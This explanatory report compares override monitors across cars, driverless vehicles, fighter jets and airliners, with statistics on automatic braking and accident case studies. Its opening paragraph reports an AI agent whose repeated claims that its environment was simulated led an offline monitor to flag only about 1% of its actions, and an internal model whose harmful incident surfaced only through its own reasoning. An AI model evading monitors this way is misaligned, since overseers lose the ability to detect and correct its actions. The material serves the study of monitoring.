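The replay also provides evidence on whether a monitor should see the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's separate offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated and the monitor therefore treated the actions as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's own words from the classifier. In the internal model's case, however, the offline monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning, which was the only clear sign that something was wrong.

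METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and base it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. Anthropic's report treats monitoring after the fact separately from controls that block actions, and the review did not independently test either.

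## Collision avoidance in cars, driverless vehicles and fighter aircraft

So many cars now have automatic braking that researchers can compare crash rates with and without it. Driverless cars and fighter jets have more elaborate monitors, but there is far less data on how much they help.

### How emergency braking decides to act

An automatic emergency braking system tracks objects ahead with a camera, a radar or both. Many times a second it estimates the distance to each object and how fast the car is closing on it. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. If a car is closing at 20 metres per second on an object 40 metres ahead, the time to collision is 2 seconds. As this time shrinks, a typical system first warns the driver and then brakes.

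A system that braked whenever a collision was possible would often interrupt drivers who were about to steer around an obstacle. Designers therefore prefer to wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, and at low speeds the car can still stop in time. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and the driver can get past an obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s². The sideways move takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the time needed for braking increases with speed.

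At 10 metres per second (22 mph), the system can wait to brake until 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is too late to steer clear. At 22 metres per second (49 mph), it has to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact, while the driver still has half a second in which to begin a swerve. If the system waits that half second and the driver doesn't swerve, the car hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second (29 mph). With these figures, the last moment to brake and the last moment to steer coincide at about 32 mph. Above that speed, designers have to choose between overriding some drivers who would have steered clear and letting some crashes happen at a lower speed.

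The system must also decide whether the object is a real obstacle. A metal plate in the road reflects radar strongly but can be driven over, and a car parked on the outside of a bend is straight ahead only until the road turns. Designers can make the system wait to brake until the camera and radar agree, or until it gets several readings in a row. Both methods reduce false braking but make missed or late braking more likely.

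### The PARTS study

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a data-sharing arrangement between car makers and NHTSA. The MITRE Corporation runs it as a third party and analyzes the data. For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records to police crash reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the study.

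Cars with automatic braking are newer than those without, and their owners may drive more or less, or on different roads. The study had no mileage figures to correct for this, so it used *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates each group's exposure to traffic from a type of crash that the monitor should not affect. The study compared crashes in which a car ran into the back of another vehicle, which automatic braking is meant to prevent, with control crashes in which the car was struck from behind. Both categories include only two-vehicle crashes.

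Let $S$ be the number of striking crashes and $C$ the number of control crashes, with the subscript 1 for cars with automatic braking and 0 for cars without. The estimated reduction is

$$E = 1 - \frac{S_1/C_1}{S_0/C_0}$$

Suppose cars without the system strike another vehicle 1,000 times and are struck 1,000 times, while cars with it strike another vehicle 400 times and are struck 800 times. The second group was struck 80% as often, so it seems to have had 80% as much exposure and should have had 800 striking crashes without the system. It had 400, so the estimated reduction is 50%.

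PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. Few cars built after 2019 lacked automatic braking, so PARTS had almost nothing to compare the newest cars with. It measured how crash odds had changed with model year among older cars without the system, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it.

| | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
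|---|---:|---:|
| Front-to-rear crashes, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Pedestrian and cyclist crashes, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Pedestrian and cyclist, moderate or worse injury | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% |
| Pedestrian and cyclist, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

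The pedestrian and cyclist figures compare cars whose braking systems also respond to pedestrians and cyclists with cars that lack this feature.

These results are close to a conditional miss rate, the share of drivers' failures that the system also misses. A front-to-rear crash happens when the driver of the striking car fails to stop in time, and about 51% of the crashes that would otherwise have happened still happen with the system fitted. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the figure is over 91%. Both figures include cars whose owners had switched the system off, because the records list only what the factory installed. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 also had its built-in braking disabled.

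Serious and fatal crashes may have fallen less because of high speeds and impaired drivers, which PARTS suggests are often beyond what the systems are designed for. This is consistent with the limits on the speeds at which the systems' braking works. Part of the larger reduction in injury crashes comes from crashes that still happened but hurt nobody badly, which the method can't distinguish from crashes that never happened.

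Braking systems were also less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on wet or slippery roads and on curves. Common-mode failure would produce this pattern, since darkness and rain hide hazards from both cameras and drivers. But PARTS examined each condition separately, so other causes could also explain it. Drivers at night are more often drunk or tired, and rain lengthens the stopping distance even when the system detects the hazard perfectly. For pedestrian braking, PARTS found no condition that made a significant difference, but with only 4,173 crashes among equipped cars, it could easily have missed one.

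The systems reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 and by 51.6% for 2021–2023, though the study's summary gives 44% and 53%.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the override. Every car with automatic braking also had forward collision warning, so the 49.1% is the combined effect of the warning and the braking. PARTS did not analyse warning-only cars separately, because too few newer models had the warning alone. The study also pools camera-only systems with those that add radar, so it can't show whether radar detects more of the hazards that drivers miss at night.

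### How false braking could distort the estimate

The method works only if automatic braking does not change the number of control crashes, in which a car is hit from behind. But braking for no reason makes such a crash likely. Each one would increase $C_1$ and count as evidence that equipped cars are driven more, rather than as harm caused by the monitor, so the estimated reduction would be too high. Correct overrides could have the same effect, since a system may brake harder than the driver behind expects.

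If equipped cars suffer a fraction $k$ more rear impacts because of their braking systems, the true ratio of striking crashes is $(1+k)$ times the published one. For all front-to-rear crashes, the published ratio is 0.509:

| Extra rear impacts on equipped cars | True reduction in striking crashes |
|---:|---:|
| None | 49.1% |
| 5% | 46.6% |
| 10% | 44.0% |
| 20% | 38.9% |
| 96% | 0% |

Automatic braking would have to almost double a car's chance of being hit from behind to cancel out its benefit. No plausible amount of false braking would therefore overturn the main result, although the narrow confidence interval makes that result look more precise than it is.

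The pedestrian result is more fragile, because a 9% increase in rear impacts would account for the entire 8.5% reduction. The bias is probably smaller than that, since many of the cars without pedestrian braking had ordinary automatic braking and would sometimes brake unnecessarily too. Only the difference in unnecessary braking between the groups would distort the result.

PARTS assumes that its control crashes are unaffected but does not test this in the study. It supports the assumption by citing a separate comparison that used the mileage of individual vehicles. Mileage is a good check on this bias because false braking doesn't increase the miles a car drives.

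Even if the estimate of striking crashes were unbiased, the extra rear impacts would offset part of the benefit. Suppose that, without automatic braking, a group of cars would strike 1,000 vehicles and be struck from behind 1,000 times. If the system increases rear impacts by 5%, the published ratio implies 466 fewer striking crashes and 50 more rear impacts, a net reduction of 416 crashes.

### The Honda investigations

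Complaints about Hondas provide some evidence on how often false braking causes crashes. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1.7 million Hondas after owners reported that the brakes had come on with nothing in the way. In April 2024, it widened the inquiry to about 3 million Accords and CR-Vs and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which, according to Carrier Management (2024), is required before the agency can demand a recall.

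By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding Honda's own records and removing duplicates brought the totals to 2,876 reports, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. Injuries probably outnumber crashes because hard braking can hurt people inside a car that hits nothing.

A second investigation covers the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports on an estimated 295,125 vehicles, or about one for every 620 vehicles, compared with one for every 1,040 in the larger investigation. Three of the reports allege a crash. The document's text counts two reports of injury, while its table lists three incidents with eight people hurt.

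Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said their dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Each account could be true of some events. A driver who never noticed a hazard would think a correct override was false. A system that misreads a particular shadow or bend would work normally on a dealer's test drive. Without a recording of what the sensors detected, investigators often can't tell which happened.

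A federal jury also heard the dispute in March 2026, in a class action on behalf of more than 100,000 drivers. Honda's lawyer argued that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by industry standards (Varona, 2026, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*). The jury rejected the drivers' contract claims and deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action*).

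In July 2026, Honda told its dealers that programming problems could cause unexpected deceleration in certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs, and offered new software for the braking system (Blank, 2026, *Product Update*). This suggests that the complaints did not come only from misunderstanding. Honda issued the fix as a product update, and it leaves out the 2021–2022 Accords and 2020–2022 CR-Vs that NHTSA's investigation also covers. NHTSA opened both engineering analyses without concluding that the cars were defective, and neither the partial verdict nor the update settles whether they were.

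The complaints allow a rough check on the PARTS result. The 98 million vehicles it covered had 582,721 striking crashes and were struck more often than they struck others, so they had at least 5.9 rear impacts per 1,000 vehicles. At that rate, three million Hondas would have at least 17,800. Even if all 47 alleged crashes were rear impacts, they would add less than 0.3% to that total. If only one in ten such crashes reached the records, the addition would be about 2.6%, and the estimated reduction would fall from 49.1% to about 48%. If only one in a hundred did, the reduction would fall to about 36%. Nobody knows the true share, since a driver hit from behind may call an insurer and never complain to NHTSA.

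Cars with automatic braking in the study had 115,223 striking crashes, and a 49.1% reduction implies that the system prevented about 111,000 others. Averaged over all 98 million vehicles in the study, that is 1.1 prevented crashes per 1,000 vehicles, or about 3,400 for a fleet of 3 million. The real figure for equipped cars should be higher, because many of the 98 million had no automatic braking and the crash reports cover only 16 states. If Honda's system performs about as well as the average, it prevented more crashes than it caused, unless fewer than about one in 70 of the crashes it caused were recorded.

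That average may not apply to Honda, one of the nine manufacturers in the study. PARTS publishes no results for individual companies, so the pooled figure would hide a system with unusually many false interventions. The people hurt by a false intervention are also usually not those the system saves, and a favourable total does not excuse a manufacturer for leaving a known software fault in place.

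### The US braking standard

NHTSA's standard for automatic braking, FMVSS 127, tests for both failure to brake and unnecessary braking. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, must avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and must detect faults in its braking system. To check for unnecessary braking, one test has the car drive over a steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay across holes, and another has it pass between two parked cars. The system fails either test if it adds braking of 0.25 g or more, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

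These two tests can expose a crude fault, but they can't show that false braking is rare. If the 3 million Hondas had each covered 40,000 miles, the 2,876 reports would amount to one for every 42 million miles. And if owners reported only one false activation in a thousand, the brakes would have come on wrongly about once every 42,000 miles. A car with that fault could pass both tests hundreds of times. Manufacturers could estimate the rate much better by recording every activation in ordinary driving and having people label a random sample.

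The standard also requires systems to operate at speeds where the choice between errors is hardest, up to 90 mph when approaching another vehicle. At 90 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 2.5 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, when the driver still has plenty of time to change lanes. The obstacle is also harder to identify at that distance. The no-contact tests stop at 62 mph, so at higher speeds a system can comply by braking later and only reducing the force of the crash.

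NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and gave large manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. On November 24, 2026, it proposed extending that deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

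The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a legal challenge to the standard is on hold in a federal appeals court.

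IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. New cars would therefore still have automatic braking during the delay, but better performance would come later, particularly in the dark, where current pedestrian systems most need to improve. How many lives would be lost to the delay depends on whether the extra two years produce systems that brake for more pedestrians without also braking more often for shadows. The tests of 2025 models show that braking for more pedestrians is difficult, but NHTSA's announcement gives no figures on false braking.

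### Collision checkers in driverless cars

The primary system in a driverless car is software, and a monitor built from the same software could easily make the same mistakes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its cars a separate collision checker. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* reprints the company's own account of the design. The main driving system locates the car, detects what is around it, predicts how other road users will move, plans a path and controls the car along it. The checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the planned path is safe, and intervenes if it is not.

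An ordinary emergency braking system has to predict whether a human driver will steer around a parked lorry. Zoox's checker has the car's planned path, so it can determine whether the car will go around the lorry without waiting until it is too late to steer. It can also reject a turn across a cyclist's path before the car begins to turn.

Separate perception helps when the main system overlooks or misidentifies something. For example, if its object detector classifies a person pushing a bicycle as harmless clutter, a second system that only measures where solid objects are could still detect that the path is blocked. But Zoox does not mention separate sensors in its account, and one company developed both systems, so they could share sensor faults or false assumptions.

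Zoox judges the safety of the whole vehicle by estimating how many miles it would drive per collision, injury and death. It compares these estimates with human crash data, adjusted for the robotaxis' speeds and roads, and aims to be significantly safer than human drivers. Every new software release, hardware change or change to operating procedures has to meet the targets before the company uses it on public roads.

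The estimates come from several kinds of test. In simulation, an optimiser searches for the conditions most likely to lead to a collision, and engineers weight the results by how often the fleet meets such conditions. They also replay recorded drives with the latest software. On closed courses, they stage scenes that are hard to simulate realistically, such as those that depend on what the sensors detect. Zoox has a separate set of simulations for rare emergencies that barely affect the average, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

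This safety measure has an advantage over the PARTS method because it counts harm to everyone in a collision, including people in other vehicles. If the checker brakes unnecessarily and a car runs into the back of the robotaxi, the crash counts against Zoox. Misses and false interventions both count toward the total in proportion to the harm they do.

But the total does not show how much the checker contributes. Zoox's account gives no figures for how often the checker intervenes, how many of its interventions are needed, or how often it misses a dangerous path. A robotaxi might meet its targets entirely because its planner is good, with a checker that almost never acts, or because its checker usually catches the mistakes of a planner that often errs. In the second case, the car would be much more exposed to any fault that affected both the planner and the checker.

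Zoox already has most of what it would need to measure the difference. Its engineers could replay recorded drives in simulation with the checker switched off. If they did this for 1,000 interventions and 50 replays ended in a collision, the checker would have prevented about 50 collisions and stopped about 950 safe plans. They would also need to count the collisions that the checker's braking caused and those that happened without any intervention. Replays are less reliable once the robotaxi departs from what it did in the recording, because the simulator then has to generate other road users' responses instead of using the recorded ones.

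The same gap exists for Mobileye's Guardian, which is supported mainly by the theory of independent errors. Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers can show that the planner, sensors, checker and remote staff together are safer than a person, but not how the crash rate would change if the company removed the checker.

### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground, usually after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or concentrating on a target for too long. Several times a second, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies this recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

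Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, and needs 2 seconds to roll upright. It loses about 280 metres of height during the roll. Part of the 5 g offsets gravity, so the pull-up bends the path at about 4 g, which at this speed gives a curve with a radius of roughly 1,000 metres. The jet loses another 300 metres of height as it levels out along that curve. The last safe moment to start the recovery is therefore at a height of about 580 metres.

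The test pilots' 1.5-second limit, beyond which an automatic recovery would bother them, corresponds to about 210 metres of height in this dive. The system therefore has to begin its recovery between roughly 790 and 580 metres above the ground. This range is narrower in a shallower dive. At 10 degrees, the jet descends at only 35 metres per second, or about 50 metres in 1.5 seconds.

The developers of the fighter aircraft system ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and last prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. They used this order to resolve conflicts during design. Taken literally, the first requirement would rule out every override, because any sudden manoeuvre carries some risk. The system does not intervene when its navigation data look unreliable, although this leaves the pilot unprotected. If a pilot is deliberately flying low through a valley,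 the system delays intervening, even though this leaves less room for error. The pilot can also override the recovery.

This ranking accepts more misses in return for fewer false interventions. One reason is that fighter pilots routinely fly close to the ground, and very few of their dives would end in a crash. With a base rate that low, even a small false-intervention rate would make most recoveries false. A sudden 5 g pull-up could also spoil an attack or take the aircraft into another one's path, and pilots who did not trust the system could switch it off.

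Drivers' complaints about Honda suggest what happens without such a limit. But car makers can't simply copy the Auto GCAS ranking. Auto GCAS only has to predict the aircraft's path, because the ground doesn't move and is already mapped. A braking system also has to predict the movements of pedestrians and other cars, so it uses up its margin for error much sooner.

### Counting saves and comparing crash rates

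The usual evidence for Auto GCAS is a count of saves, times when the aircraft would have hit the ground if the system had not acted. When the US National Aeronautic Association awarded the developers its Collier Trophy in 2019, the system had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s, one of which had two people on board. The number of F-16s saved has since passed ten.

The total number of saves depends partly on which aircraft are included, and the F-22's inclusion is disputed. Its monitor, often called Line in the Sky, is simpler than the F-16's. It pulls the aircraft up when it is about to descend below a set altitude, without predicting a path over mapped terrain. A pilot who survives because of it is a save for automatic recovery, but not evidence that terrain prediction works, so adding F-22 events to the F-16 total mixes the records of two different monitors. Anyone quoting a total should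 say which aircraft and system it covers.

How strong the evidence is that the system prevented a crash depends on what the pilot would otherwise have done. The student pilot over Arizona in 2016 was unconscious and seconds from the ground, and would almost certainly have crashed without it. But the system may act up to 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment, so some pilots who had just begun to pull up when it took over would have recovered by themselves. Engineers can use flight recordings to calculate whether a pilot's own pull-up would have cleared the ground, but the recordings can't show what a pilot who had not yet reacted would have done a second later.

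A count of saves also leaves out failures. To calculate a conditional miss rate, investigators would have to include cases where aircraft with the system crashed into terrain. If there were 12 saves and 3 such crashes, the system would have missed 3 of 15 dangers, or 20%. Some of those crashes might have happened while the system was inactive because of a navigation fault. They belong in the figure for the whole aircraft, though they are weak evidence about the quality of the terrain prediction. Investigators would have to count any crashes caused by unneeded recoveries separately.

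Comparing crash rates with and without a monitor doesn't require judging what each pilot would have done. The rates reflect saves, misses and harm from false interventions, along with any change in how people fly because they have the system. But fighters seldom fly into the ground, so a drop in crashes may be due to chance. If a fleet was expected to have 10 such crashes over several years and had 3 with the monitor fitted, chance alone would produce so few only about 1% of the time. If a smaller fleet was expected to have 5 and had 2, chance alone would produce so few about 12% of the time, and nobody could be confident that the monitor had helped. Training, missions and aircraft also change over the years, which makes a before-and-after comparison harder.

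The reverse is true for cars. PARTS had data on over half a million striking crashes, enough to estimate the average benefit to within a percentage point, apart from any bias. A count of saves would be nearly worthless, because automatic braking often comes on a moment before the driver would have braked anyway. Counting each activation without a crash as a save would credit the system with stops that the driver would have made.

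Complaints from Honda's customers pointed to unneeded braking, a fault that the pooled crash data could not reveal, though the complaints could not show how common it was. Most unneeded braking causes no crash and so never reaches a police report. When it does cause one, the PARTS method treats the crash as a sign of exposure to traffic. Investigators can study each fighter crash individually, including those in which the monitor was fitted and did not save the aircraft.

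## What accident investigations show about overrides

Crash statistics can show how much a monitor helps on average, but not what happens inside it when it fails. Accident investigators can often work this out for a single event, because cars, aircraft and rockets record what their sensors detected and what their computers commanded.

### Uber in Tempe: two braking systems that did not brake

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It reconstructs the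 last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the driving system did |
|---:|---:|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
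| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged as the operator turned the wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered people doing this.

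Uber called the one-second pause *action suppression*. It applied whenever avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During the pause, the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because false alarms would otherwise have caused extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to soften the impact.

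Removing only the pause would have changed little. When the pause began, the system had already failed to recognise the danger for more than four seconds, and the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber's limits allowed the braking to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, if she had stayed in the car's path. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

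The XC90 also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which was an independent monitor in most important respects. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which system's commands to follow if both sent them.

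Volvo, not the NTSB, simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations the car missed her because braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's recognised the emergency, so much of the difference came from how hard each system was allowed to brake.

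These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians. In the PARTS crash data, pedestrian braking prevented a much smaller share of crashes. But when Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concludes that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

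Volvo's braking was off and Uber's was held back, so the operator was the only fallback. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing its operators. The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

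Uber resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's braking switched on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system's commands should take priority. Engineers could therefore have solved both problems before the crash, though it would have taken time. Uber also removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so that result doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at the higher speed.

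### Qantas flight 72: an override with nothing to prevent

Uber was right that a false intervention can hurt people. The flight computers of an Airbus A330 can push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes so large that the wing might stall. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), describes how they did this on October 7, 2008, to an A330 that was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth and was nowhere near a stall.

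One of the three units that supply the computers with flight data began to produce spikes (brief false values). The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

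The other two units worked normally throughout. The computers checked the three angles against each other in this way:

1. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second.
2. If the first or second differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they went back to the current readings.

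This worked for a single short spike, which would be gone by the end of the 1.2 seconds. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could arrive just as the computers returned to the current readings, and they could treat it as genuine. If the first unit then reported 50 degrees and the second reported 2, the average would be 26 degrees, which would look like a severe stall. Using the median of the three readings would have excluded any single wild value, whatever its timing.

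Airbus developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. None of them revealed the flaw, partly because nobody had fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do. The unit itself was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Its self-tests missed this fault, and it marked the resulting false angles as valid and sent them to the computers.

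The aircraft itself was never in much danger. It lost 650 feet in the first pitch-down, and the ATSB thinks it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse. The harm was in the cabin, where at least 60 passengers did not have their seat belts fastened. Designers who judged a false intervention only by its effect on the flight path would have greatly underestimated the harm. Airbus has since redesigned how the computers process the angle of attack.

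### The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function that kept acting

False angle-of-attack data also started the events that led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

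MCAS is only partly an override layer. According to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to make the column feel heavier. MCAS did not evaluate whether a pilot's action was dangerous, and is better described as part of the aircraft's ordinary controls than as a monitor.

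But MCAS did have a monitor's power to act against the pilot. On all 737s, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from moving in the nose-down direction. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling. The crashes are good evidence about what can happen when automation has this power, but not about how well monitors judge danger.

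Flight 610 had two angle-of-attack sensors. The left one read about 21 degrees higher than the right, because an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. MCAS used only the sensor belonging to whichever of the two flight computers was in charge, and the computers took turns from one flight to the next. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, the following cycle began:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. A full movement at low speed was 2.5 degrees and took about nine seconds.
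2. The captain pressed the trim switches on the control column, which interrupted MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
3. Releasing the switches reset MCAS. Five seconds later the sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain reversed most of each movement and kept the stabiliser setting at roughly 5 or 6 units, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

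Boeing's design assumed that pilots would use the trim switches to undo each movement completely. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, it also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The crew had little information to help them. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* notes that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots about MCAS or how to disable it. A software error also meant that the warning for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display. About 20% of airlines had chosen this display, but Lion Air had not.

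Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. MCAS itself stayed the same, so the crew were still the fallback if it activated wrongly. The second crash came four months later, and only then did the FAA ground the aircraft. Before it allowed the MAX to fly again, it required Boeing to make these changes:

| Weakness in the original design | Change |
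|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| MCAS could activate again after each correction by the pilot | It can activate once, and then only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Repeated movements could leave pilots unable to hold the nose up | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
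| A rare computer fault could move the stabiliser | A new monitor detects wrong commands from the flight computers and shuts them down |
| The sensor warning depended on an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |

Unlike MCAS, the new check on the flight computers is a monitor in the full sense. It guards against a fault that Boeing and the FAA found by analysing the whole system, and that did not contribute to either crash.

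With two sensors, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which. Turning MCAS off is a reasonable fallback because the aircraft rarely flies in conditions that require it. The 21-degree disagreement on flight 610 was almost four times the new threshold. The comparison does not protect against every false reading, because if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS uses only the other. A false reading from that sensor could still activate MCAS, but only for a single limited movement, and the FAA considers two such failures on one flight extremely improbable.

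The FAA also required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Few monitors that hand control to a person would meet that standard.

### Ariane 5: a backup with the same fault

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket was a common-mode failure. The rocket, launched on June 4, 1996, carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement. One guided the rocket while the other ran alongside as a backup. Lions (1996), who chaired the official inquiry, traces the loss of the rocket in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*:

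1. Both units were running an alignment program that had no use after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. One of the program's values therefore grew too large for its 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767.
3. The error made the backup unit shut down, as its specification required for any such error.
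4. The main unit shut down for the same reason in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds long. It sent out a diagnostic code, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data.
5. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself, about 40 seconds into the flight.

The shutdown was a kind of override. Each unit's error handling stopped its processor and relied on the other unit to take over. This works well when a component fails at random, but here the flight path triggered the same software fault in both units, and a third copy would have failed too. Neither shutdown was necessary, because the hardware in both units still worked and the program that had failed no longer served a purpose.

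Engineers identified seven variables that could cause the error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. There is no evidence that anyone checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path. Tests of the complete flight used software models in place of the real units. The Lions report concludes that feeding simulated flight signals into a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault.

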